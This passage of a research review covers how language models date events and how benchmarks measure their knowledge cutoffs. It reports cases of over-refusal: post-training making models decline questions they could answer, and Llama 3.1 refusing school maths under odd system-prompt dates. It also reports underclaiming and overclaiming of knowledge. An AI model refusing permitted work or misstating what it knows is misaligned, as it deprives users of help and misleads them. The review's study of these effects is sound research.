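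The rounding hypothesis predicts that a model will show more forward telescoping (dating events too recently) when asked "how many years ago?" than when asked "in which year?". Round calendar years, such as 1990, 2000 and 2010, are evenly spaced, so rounding to them makes answers cluster on those years without making them too recent overall. Round distances are often unevenly spaced. If a model rounds to 5, 10, 20 or 30 years ago, it will answer "10 years ago" for anything from 7.5 to 15 years ago. The midpoint of that range is 11.25, so the answer is 1.25 years too recent on average.

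The accessibility hypothesis is hard to test on existing models because texts that mention an event often also give its date. More mentions could therefore make a model's date for the event more accurate without making it later. A cleaner experiment would train a model on invented events, with the same number of dated sentences for each event, and vary only the number of undated ones. The hypothesis predicts that the model would give later dates to events with more undated mentions.

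The opposite might also be true for a language model. People forget events over time, so a detailed memory suggests a recent event, but text about an event accumulates. An event from two months before the cutoff has had only two months to attract articles. Among events close to the cutoff, more text could therefore be a sign that an event is older.

Reconstruction can be tested by finding the year at which errors switch from too late to too early. If the prior comes from the training data and centers on 2015, the model should date poorly documented events from before 2015 too late and those from after 2015 too early. The turning point should move if developers train the model on text with a different mix of years. But a model could also take its prior from the question, as Rubin and Baddeley's psychologists made errors towards the middle of a two-year period. Researchers can check this by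 placing the same event in a list of old events and in a list of recent ones. If the model's date changes with the list, at least part of the bias comes from the prompt.

### Where the comparison fails

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so its memory of an event doesn't fade over the years as a person's does. If a model makes larger errors about older events, the cause has to be in its training or in the question.

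This difference may matter less than it appears for public events. In *Placing events in time*, younger and older people chose dates for famous events that only the older group had lived through. The older group knew more about the events overall but was no better at dating them. The *60 Minutes* experiment also suggests that a sense of elapsed time helps with only the last month or two. For older events, people rely on facts and inference, which a model could also use.

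People and language models also learn about events in different orders. A person experiences 2019 before 2020, but developers usually mix texts from many years together, so a model may process a page about 2020 before one about 1914. Training stages are a partial exception to this mixing. In the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, the year at which verb tenses switch moved when the mix of training data changed between stages. Data from a late stage could therefore affect which year a model treats as the present, even if the texts within that stage are in random order.

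Repetition also affects people and language models differently. Storms found that people made somewhat smaller dating errors for the events they had talked or thought about most often, although this explained less than 4% of the variation. People rarely mention the exact date when they retell a story, whereas news articles and encyclopedia entries often include it. Repeated articles can therefore teach a model a date much more directly than repeated conversations would teach a person.

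Models may also confuse an event's date with the publication date of a page about it, a source of error that none of the four explanations includes. For example, a page published in 2015 about an event in 1990 can contain both years, and a model may connect the event with 2015. Since reports normally appear after the events they describe, this confusion would usually make dates too recent. A positive average error in a model could therefore come from publication dates, even if it looks just like forward telescoping in people. To separate the two causes, researchers could train models on invented events, keeping the event dates fixed and varying only the publication dates on the pages.

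## Tests that ask models to date events

Existing tests mostly use real events, so they cannot fully separate these causes, but they show how accurately models date events and how much the answers depend on the way researchers ask.

### From the year to the day

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date events between 1750 and 2023 from short descriptions on Wikipedia's pages about individual years. They left out descriptions that mentioned a year, because those would have made the date easy to guess. They asked for the year, the month or the exact day, using 3,000 events for each level of precision. The prompt for exact days asked for the form DD-MM-YYYY and did not offer "I don't know" as an answer. Only exact matches counted as correct.

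| Model | Correct year | Correct month | Correct day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Cmd-R+ | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Every model was much less accurate on days than on years. A correct day requires a correct year, so if the samples are comparable, GPT-4 gave the correct day for about 73% of the events whose year it got right (56.3 / 77.0). For Llama 3.1 the figure is about 25%. Picking a random day in the correct year would be right about 0.3% of the time, so even Llama 3.1 had learned many exact dates.

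The figures for months are less trustworthy. A model that gets the full date right also gets the month right, so accuracy should be at least as high for months as for days, but for Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 it is lower. The scoring program had to read dates in about 20 formats and may have misread some of them.

### Are the dates too recent?

Wallat and colleagues show the direction of the errors for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of its answers were close to the true year, but the wrong ones tended to be too recent. The worst was off by more than 300 years. The events in the test span only 273 years, so the model cannot have given the date of another event in the test.

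This looks like forward telescoping, but it is weak evidence about language models in general because it comes from a graph for one small model, with no average error reported. The choice of events could also explain it. If a model answers "2000" whenever it does not know the year, and the events are spread evenly from 1750 to 2023, about 91% of them happened before 2000, so nearly all of its wrong dates will be too late. The same model would date an event from 2015 fifteen years too early.

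This is the pull towards common years that the reconstruction hypothesis predicts. To distinguish it from a general shift towards the present, researchers would have to break the errors down by true year and see whether they change sign well before the cutoff. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) hints at where the sign might change, though it did not measure dating errors. It found that models' understanding of world events centered on about 2015 or earlier, although the researchers had expected a bias towards current events.

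The direction of an error can also depend on the prompt. In *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could correctly date the release of official statistics. They told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. on a certain day and asked for the latest month with published figures for an indicator such as consumer prices. They asked this ten times for each of 13 economic indicators and each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. If the model names a month whose figures are not out yet, it places their release too early, a negative dating error. If it names an old month after newer figures have appeared, it places the release of the newer figures too late, a positive error.

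Positive errors were more common. In some answers the model wrote that it was being "conservative" and would count a release only if it was very sure. Crane and colleagues then changed the prompt for two indicators, telling the model to count a release if it was 51% sure. For construction spending, positive and negative errors became about equally common and accuracy improved. For consumer prices, where the two had been roughly balanced, positive errors almost disappeared, negative errors increased and accuracy fell.

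The new prompt contained no information about release dates, so it must have changed how the model turned uncertain knowledge into an answer. Bradburn and colleagues argued that bias in the dates people give for events arises at the same step. A model's tendency to date events too recently could therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as what the model learned in training.

Most of the errors in *Total Recall?* were of only a few days. In early January 2015, for example, the model treated the December jobs report as already published. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but that month it came out on the 9th. For any single indicator, most of the model's ten answers named figures that were not out yet on less than 7% of days, but this happened for at least one of the 13 indicators on 20.2% of days. If the errors were independent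 across indicators, an average rate of 1.7% per indicator would be enough to produce the 20.2%.

No published study appears to have measured signed errors in event dates for the frontier models of 2026. Two papers report signed errors on other tasks, but a model could fail at either task and still date events correctly. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) reports, by century, how far six models erred towards warm or cold when judging the climate. The bias persisted after the researchers removed explicit dates from the texts, which they interpret as a pull towards present-day conditions. *Chronologic* (2026) measures the signed difference in years between the period whose prose a model should imitate and the period its writing seems to come from.

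### Dating events and putting them in order

A model that knows the years of two events should also know which came first. Wallat and colleagues tested this by asking models whether one event happened before another. The models had to answer "True" or "False", so guessing would be right half the time.

| Years between the events | GPT-4 | Cmd-R+ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 52.8% |
| 1 | 56.9% | 50.6% |
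| 5 | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 57.8% |
| 30 | 79.4% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 70.4% |

These scores are lower than the models' accuracy in dating single events would suggest. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of events, so it should know both years for about 59% of pairs (0.77 × 0.77). Guessing on the rest would bring its score to about 80%, even for events only one year apart. It scored 56.9% on those. Cmd-R+ should reach 78.5% by the same calculation, but it fell short of that even for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 scored near 50% however far apart the events were. The scores for the other three models are probably faulty, since each model has exactly the same score at one, ten and 100 years.

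One possible reason for the gap is that models favor a particular answer. *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data* (2024) asked models about the order of events in short passages. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 chose "before" 1,057 times and "after" 519 times, while GPT-3.5 had a different pattern. Such a preference lowers a model's ordering score without affecting the dates it gives.

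Models can also make mistakes when comparing dates they are given. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) put the start and end years of two events in the prompt and asked true-or-false questions about how the two periods were related. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly, but only 78% when letters replaced the events' names, even though the prompt still contained all the years it needed. With the names present, it had probably relied partly on what it had learned about the events.

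To control for missing knowledge, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly. The model then ordered every pair correctly, but it got the whole order right for only 45% of lists of five events, 10% of lists of ten and no lists of 20. Most events were still near their proper places, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 for the lists of 20.

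Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered every list of US presidents correctly, up to the full 43 in the test. GPT-4.1 correctly ordered only 10% of the lists of 20 presidents. A reasoning model can write down each president's term and then sort by it, as Claude did in a published trace. The order of the presidents is unusually well known, so the perfect scores may not carry over to obscure events. But the scores suggest that much of the gap between dating and ordering arises when a model has to answer immediately.

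The same study asked GPT-4.1 to spot anachronisms, such as a president using a technology that did not exist yet. The model's accuracy was at least 90%, but its errors included accepting that Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president. Questions that involved more dates were harder. When asked whether several presidents were all alive at the same time, in mixed batches of six questions, the model was 95% accurate for two presidents and 85% accurate for four.

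### Why "17 years ago" is harder than "in 2006"

Wallat and colleagues also took 3,000 questions that ended with a year and replaced the year with how long ago it was. For example, they asked a model which team the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for "in 2006" and then "17 years ago". Its answer changed from Fiorentina to Inter Milan.

To answer the second question, a model has to settle on the current year, subtract 17 and retrieve the fact for 2006. The researchers made the first two steps easy. They calculated each distance from the year that the model gave as the current one, and checked that the models could say what year it was five years ago. Even so, of the questions that each model answered correctly with a year, GPT-4 answered only about 70% correctly with a distance, and Llama 3.1 answered 50%. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between answers, because the comparison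 ignores questions that a model got right only with a distance.

Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, suggest that the cause is in the training text. A reader can learn little about when something happened from a phrase like "two years ago" without knowing when the page was written, so a model can learn more from the calendar years in its training data. In the 2025 study, adding how long ago the event happened to questions that had no date raised accuracy by 18.5% on average, and replacing that with a calendar year raised it by a further 28%. It therefore helps to name the year when asking a model about the past.

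The 2024 study also sorted errors into four types. It tested models that are now mainly of historical interest, including text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The examples below come from several models.

| Type of error | Example | Rate for text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal shift: the answer belongs to a neighboring period | *Forrest Gump* won seven Oscars in 1994 (correct: *Schindler's List*) | 6.3% |
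| Temporal inertia: an older fact displaces a newer one | Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2020 (correct: Tampa Bay Buccaneers) | 18.8% |
| Time invariance: the answer is the same for every year | Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid, whatever the year | 62.5% |
| Referencing error: the model fails on a relative date | "Unknown" for the state that Tuscany joined 162 years ago, but "Italy" for 1859 | 35% |

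The rates measure different things, so they are not shares of one total. The rate for time invariance is the share of relations for which the model never changed its answer, while the rate for referencing errors is the loss of accuracy when a distance in time replaces a year. Time invariance can make a correct answer misleading. A model that says Ronaldo played for Real Madrid whatever the year will be right about 2012, but it may not have learned when he played there.

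### Invented dates

A model that has learned only the decade of an event can still give an exact day. If it assigns equal probability to all 3,653 days of the 1960s, the date it gives has about a 0.03% chance of being right, but looks just like a date the model learned from hundreds of pages. The format DD-MM-YYYY may make this worse, because a model that answers straight away has to write the day before the year, which is usually the part it has learned best.

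Wallat and colleagues report that one model's answer dated the birth of Peking opera to 1 January 1759 and another answer gave the impossible date "23-25-2020". Their scoring also gave no credit for leaving out an uncertain day. It read "April 2020" as 1 April 2020, which would be wrong for an event on 17 April. A blind guess at the day would have had a better chance of scoring, as Kalai and colleagues argue about tests in general.

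Questions about things that do not exist show most clearly when a model is making up dates, because no date can be right. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and checked that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models when these things began or took place, what they were, where they were and whether they existed. Across all these questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave made-up information 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3% of the time.

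Llama 3.1 8B rarely invented information about made-up things, even though it was the least accurate model in Wallat and colleagues' test of real events. Its low rate of invention may partly reflect a general tendency to decline, since models that declined more questions about made-up things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. On average, the six main models gave made-up information in 16.2% of answers when asked whether something existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Asking what something means assumes that it exists, as does asking "When was it first introduced?"

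With real events, it is harder to tell an invented date from a near miss, and the size of the error is not enough to decide. GPT-4o's date for Adam Kalai's dissertation was one year off, but the title it gave was wrong, so the year may have been a lucky guess. A large error does not prove that the model invented the date either. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that wrong dates could mislead models even about facts they seemed to know very well, and that some of those dates were far from the true period.

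A better method, from research on citations, is to check the details around the date. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) distinguishes references that have a wrong year or author but still lead to a real publication from references that lead to none. It found 23 references that led to no publication, all in answers from Claude. Researchers can calculate a dating error only for references to real publications. The others have no true year for comparison, so including them in an average would be meaningless.

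Checking each detail of a reference separately does not work. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found invented references with real-sounding authors and plausible journals, in which only the combination was false. Researchers also need to decide how large a difference in dates to allow, because one work can have several correct dates. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a year as wrong only if it is off by more than the usual gap between a preprint and its final version.

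How often models invent references depends heavily on the model and the method. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), earlier studies found rates from 18% to 95%. In references to real works, titles were the most accurate part, and numbers such as volume and page were often wrong.

A large set of answers can show whether a model's wrong dates are near misses or inventions, which a single answer cannot. Suppose a model gives the right year for 1,000 events but the wrong day for 600 of them. If the wrong days are near misses, most should fall within a few days of the true date. If the model invented them, only about one in 12 should be in the right month. Wallat and colleagues score a date that is one day off the same as one that is 11 months off, so their results cannot distinguish near misses from inventions. Asking the same question several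 times can also help, since invented dates are likely to vary more.

### Missing knowledge, failed retrieval and forced answers

GPT-4 gave the wrong year for 23% of the events. A wrong year alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The model may never have learned the correct year, it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it from that particular description, or it may have been unsure and given a year only because the prompt required one.

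Failed retrieval is a real possibility, because models often answer a question about a fact in one direction but not in the other. Wallat and colleagues asked, for example, who the American president was in 2005, and when Bush was president. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of such questions correctly in the first form, but only 16.5% correctly in both forms. The second form is harder because it requires the start and end of a period instead of one name, so failed retrieval doesn't explain the whole drop.

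The required format can also greatly change the results. When Crane and colleagues first asked Claude for economic figures, it often gave a range or no answer, so they told it to always answer and never give a range. That made the answers easier to score but removed signs of uncertainty. In *ChronoSense*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13% on true-or-false questions about how two periods were related, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because many of its answers were neither "True" nor "False". When allowed to reason step by step, it scored 75%. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, three worked examples in the prompt cut Gemini's error in dating medieval events from 6.7 to 2.8 years. The model was extracting events from texts, so the examples probably helped by clarifying the task.

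A better test would ask about each event in three ways: allowing "I don't know" as an answer, offering a choice of four years, and requiring an exact date. If a model declines the first question but gives a date for the third, it gave the date because the question required one. If it picks the right year from the four more often than chance but rarely gives it without the options, part of the problem is that it fails to retrieve what it has learned. If it does no better than chance with the four years, it probably never learned the date, although a different description of the event might still elicit it.

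## Tests of where a model's knowledge ends and where it says it ends

To find where a model's knowledge ends, researchers can ask it about events from every month of several years and look for the point at which its answers stop being right. The results are ambiguous if the model answers "I don't know" to every question about events after a certain month. Its knowledge may have ended there, or post-training may have made it decline questions about later events that it could have answered.

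### Questions about the news

*LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. The researchers used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from newspaper and broadcaster websites, then checked them by hand. They kept only questions whose answers nobody could have known in advance. The date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive qualifies, but the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022 does not, because calendars list it years ahead.

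The prompt tells each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. Another language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. On 500 questions, these scores agreed well with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a separate pass, the grading model marks refusals and evasions.

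An algorithm called PELT then looks for drops in the scores. It divides the scores, in date order, into stretches, each with its own average. Adding a stretch never worsens the fit, so the algorithm adds one only if that improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

Suppose eight questions score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. If the algorithm splits the list in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to 1.5. With a penalty of 1, the algorithm makes this split because it improves the fit by 4.5. It doesn't split the first four scores further, since the best split would improve the fit by only 0.25.

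The table compares the drops for five models with the dates that developers report and the dates that the models give when asked.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
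| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

For Grok-4, the scores support xAI's date, and the model's own answer is about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B's scores drop ten months before its reported cutoff, and the model's own answer is two years before that drop. Sources differ by a month on the reported cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, gives June 2024.

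When asked for their cutoff, models usually give a date that is too early. Of the 35 models in *LLMLagBench*, 23 have a reported cutoff. Of these, 17 gave a date earlier than the reported one and six gave the same month. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same date in one of its answers. These models plausibly learned the date from text about older chatbots, though the benchmark does not test this.

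### What the refusals reveal

An answer of "I don't know" should score zero because it contains none of the correct answer, so a drop in the average score can come from wrong answers or refusals. Dividing the average by the share of questions the model answered gives the average score for those answers alone.

| Model and period | Average score | Refused | Average when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
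| Claude Sonnet 4, before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, before September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

After February 2023, Claude Sonnet 4 declined more questions, but the answers it gave were as good as before. The scores don't show whether it knew fewer of the later stories and recognized which ones it knew, or became more cautious about recent events in general. GPT-OSS-120B still answered about two-thirds of the questions after its drop, and most of those answers were wrong.

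The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop marks the end of an initial round of pretraining, after which Anthropic added a limited amount of newer text. However, 13 of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have a drop in February 2023, and nine companies probably didn't all end a round of training in the same month. The questions may become harder from that month on, or the developers may share a source of text that covers later events less well. The drop in December 2024 is better evidence about Claude Sonnet 4 because it is much larger and close to the reported cutoff.

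### Financial facts and claims to know them

FinDendro, the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, tests a model's knowledge with questions about 2,226 facts dating from 1999 to 2026. These facts are 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Statistical agencies often revise their figures, so the benchmark uses the values they first published.

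One of the facts is US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%. In the value task, the model chooses between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In the claim task, each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so there are eight options. The dated-prediction task uses eight similar options, but with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and predict the June figure.

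A model could score well on these questions without having learned anything about the month being tested, so the researchers added two controls. For 47% of the economic figures and share prices, choosing the value closest to the previous month's gives the right answer. The researchers excluded these when measuring knowledge, leaving 1,007 numerical facts. For interest rates, "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. With four options for the numerical facts and three for the interest-rate decisions, chance accuracy is (1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340, or about 0.27.

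For a model with an accuracy of 0.80 on the 2015–2020 facts, the threshold for the knowledge boundary is 0.535, halfway between that accuracy and chance. If its average accuracy in three successive quarters is 0.61, 0.55 and 0.48, it reaches the boundary in the middle quarter. A model that used to claim knowledge of 40% of the facts reaches its claim boundary when that rate falls below 20%, half its earlier level.

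The table shows how often six models were right and how often they claimed to know the answer. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B are small models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when disclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
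| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The claim rates cover all 2,226 facts, while the accuracies exclude the easily guessed ones, so the two columns are not exactly comparable, but the differences are still too large to ignore. GPT-5 answered correctly on 61% of the facts it labeled as unknown, more than twice the chance rate. The Qwen models labeled about 70% of the facts as known but were only slightly more accurate than chance.

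All six models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, although the difference was clear within each period for only five of them. After its boundary in the third quarter of 2024, GPT-5 claimed not to know any of the facts, which was reasonable, since its accuracy on them was 33%. Before the boundary, it claimed not to know 46% of the facts but got 75% of those right. Its knowledge and claim boundaries still fall in the same quarter, because matching boundaries only mean that claims and accuracy fell at about the same time.

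GPT-5's disclaimers may be more accurate than they look. Someone who remembers that inflation was "about 3%" in June 2023 can truthfully say they do not know the figure and still pick 3.0% from the list. The wrong options differ from the right one by about a typical month's change, so a rough memory helps. Qian and colleagues also found that underclaiming was greatest for share prices, where exact values are hardest to remember. GPT-5 was right about 59% of share prices and claimed to know 5% of them. For interest-rate decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four of the larger models.

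Llama-3.3-70B has the opposite problem. Its claimed knowledge extended seven quarters past its knowledge boundary. When the researchers lowered both thresholds from one half to one third, this gap remained six or seven quarters, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

The dated-prediction task tests backtesting, a common way of judging forecasts. Instead of waiting years for real outcomes, researchers ask a model to "predict" past events as if they had not happened yet. A backtest is useful only if the model does not use what it learned about the outcome in training.

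| Model | Claimed to know, without a date | Claimed to know, with a past date | Correct, without a date | Correct, with a past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

In three of the four models, the instruction nearly eliminated claims of knowledge and left accuracy almost unchanged. GPT-5 labeled 99% of its answers about events before its knowledge boundary as predictions, and 82% of these were right. For events after the boundary, its accuracy was 39%. A researcher who backtested only on the earlier years would greatly overestimate how well GPT-5 forecasts.

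Leaving out the facts a model claims to know would not solve the problem, because GPT-5 is also accurate on many facts it says it doesn't know. A safer method is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. Such models could also be used to check whether FinDendro finds the right boundary, since their developers know exactly when the training data end. Qian and colleagues tried 11 of them, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022.

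The attempt failed because the models were too small and had learned too few of the facts for the test to find a boundary. They often picked the first option whatever the question, so the researchers instead looked at which value each model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after the cutoffs, with no clear difference for any model. The method still needs to be tested on a model that has learned the facts and has a strictly controlled cutoff.

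### Why the tests disagree about Llama 3.3

*LLMLagBench*, which uses news questions, puts Llama 3.3's likely cutoff at October 2023, shortly after the second drop in the model's scores. FinDendro, which uses financial facts, puts the model's knowledge boundary more than two years earlier, at mid-2021.

Refusals can't explain the difference. They lower the scores on the news questions, which could make the news boundary too early, but it is the later of the two. FinDendro's value task doesn't let the model decline. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because when Llama 3.3 answered as of a past date, it was right about only 29% of the 629 financial facts from after mid-2021, close to the chance rate of 27%.

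The kind of fact tested better explains the difference. On average, about ten news outlets covered each story in *LLMLagBench*, and other pages may have repeated it. Chevron's monthly closing price may appear only in a few data tables. A model can therefore learn the main news of 2022 but very few of that year's share prices. GPT-4o shows a smaller difference in the same direction, with a drop in October 2023 on news questions and a boundary in early 2023 on financial facts.

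*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses a third kind of question, which gives a model only a date and asks whether the market went up or down afterwards. The test repeats the question 20 times for each month and takes the last month in which the model recalls an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers as the end of the model's knowledge. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was December 2023, the same as Meta's reported cutoff. This result can reasonably be compared with those for Llama 3.3, because the two models' scores on the news questions drop at almost the same dates.

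However, Jia's method counts how often a model gives an outcome, right or wrong, and uses accuracy only to exclude models that appear to be guessing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the recalled direction was right in 68% of the months before the boundary. The boundary is therefore closer to the date when the model stops offering answers than to the date when its knowledge ends, and its match with Meta's cutoff may not show where that knowledge ends.

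How much a model knows about an event also depends on where it happened. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) turned events from Wikipedia's yearly pages for 22 countries and the world as a whole, covering 2015 to April 2025, into 23,446 question-answer pairs, including translations. Even for events before 2023, models were up to 40 percentage points less accurate about other countries than about the United States. *LLMLagBench* took its questions from British and American outlets, so its dates may not apply to news from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

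Knowing less makes a model's boundary harder to find, but not necessarily earlier. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model, scored so low on the news questions for all of 2021–2025 that the algorithm found no drop. The boundary for a particular use, such as European tax law or football transfers, is therefore best measured with facts of that kind.

### Underclaiming, overclaiming and trained refusal

A model underclaims when it says it does not know facts that it can identify more often than chance, as GPT-5 did with share prices. It overclaims when it says it knows facts that it often gets wrong, as the small Qwen models did. Researchers can measure both by asking for an answer even when the model denies knowing it, then comparing the model's accuracy with its claims.

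A model may underclaim because it was trained to refuse. In post-training, developers may reward a model for declining questions about events after a certain date. The model may then decline any question that looks recent, including some it could answer. But a refusal does not prove that training suppressed an answer, because a model that never learned the fact should decline too. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can change something that should not affect what the model knows and see whether the refusals change.

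Two versions of one model show how much later training can affect refusals. *LLMLagBench* compares Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, with PLLuM, a version that other developers trained further. Mistral Small declined nearly all the questions about 2025 and answered the other 15 incorrectly. PLLuM answered questions from after its boundary more freely, but only 20 of its 252 answers, or 7.9%, received full marks. Mistral Small probably knew very few of the answers it declined to give, and in this case the model that refused more was more useful.

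In *TiEBe*, most models' accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for events from 2023 to 2025, while refusals increased. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model with a reported cutoff in 2023, often refused even questions about events before its cutoff. Qwen2-72B refused more often when Almeida and colleagues translated questions into a country's own language. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the extra refusals, because the translated questions asked for the same facts. The model may have been less able to retrieve the answer in another language, or post-training may have made it more likely to refuse in languages other than English.

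Telling a model that its cutoff is later can also elicit an answer it did not give before. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden met China's President Xi in 2023, and the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, one month later than its reported cutoff, it correctly answered 15 November. The White House did not announce the meeting until 8 November, so the answer seems to reflect knowledge from after the reported cutoff that the model does not normally give. But Paleka and colleagues warn that the model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October. Questions with less predictable answers would be a stronger test.

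Refusals can spread to questions unrelated to recent events. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that odd dates in the system prompt, such as 1 May 1342, made Llama 3.1 8B refuse school mathematics problems it had otherwise solved. The paper did not find this in other model families with similar prompts.

Trained refusal lowers a model's score on LLMLagBench and can make the measured boundary too early. In FinDendro, it should affect the claim boundary much more than the knowledge boundary, because the value task requires an answer. A benchmark that used both formats on the same events could estimate how much a model withholds.

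Reported cutoffs can therefore be wrong in either direction. Someone who wants reliable answers should assume that a model's knowledge thins out before the reported cutoff, while a researcher who needs to be sure that an outcome was not in a model's training data should assume that some knowledge extends past it. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the reported cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. A model that isn't updated after release has no information about later events unless the system prompt or a search tool supplies it.

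### Models released in 2026

Jia's study covers several models from 2026. The table shows the last month in which each model still regularly recalled a market outcome.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Last month with recalled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | August 2025 | September 2025 |
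| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot) | None | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | None | December 2024 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | None | November 2024 |

Two of the three reported cutoffs are later than the measured dates, by three and six months. The one-month difference for GPT-5.4-mini is too small to mean much. When Jia varied the threshold between 5% and 20% of answers, most dates in the study moved by a month or less, but one moved by nine months. Changing the randomness of the models' answers moved another by four months. The measured dates are therefore better read as approximate ranges than exact months.

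Some of the gap comes from how the cutoff is defined. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the training data run until July 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives February 2025 for the same model because it lists the end of reliable knowledge instead. Some thinning of coverage is expected before the end of the data, but Jia's test gives October 2024, which is earlier than even Anthropic's more cautious date.

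For many Chinese models, a measured cutoff date is the only one available. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. *Re-Search* therefore uses Jia's date for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when deciding which research papers the model could have seen. This is better than no date, but a model's knowledge of research papers may end at a different time from its knowledge of market movements, as the disagreement over Llama 3.3 suggests.

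Newer models also differ greatly in how they respond when they probably do not know the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models in August 2026, without web search or extended reasoning. Of their 3,000 questions, 750 were about events after the models' cutoffs, and the rest were about invented things, obscure facts and values removed from a document. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a false answer without any qualification 16% of the time, DeepSeek V4 32%, Gemma 4 31B 39% and GPT-5.4-mini 63%.

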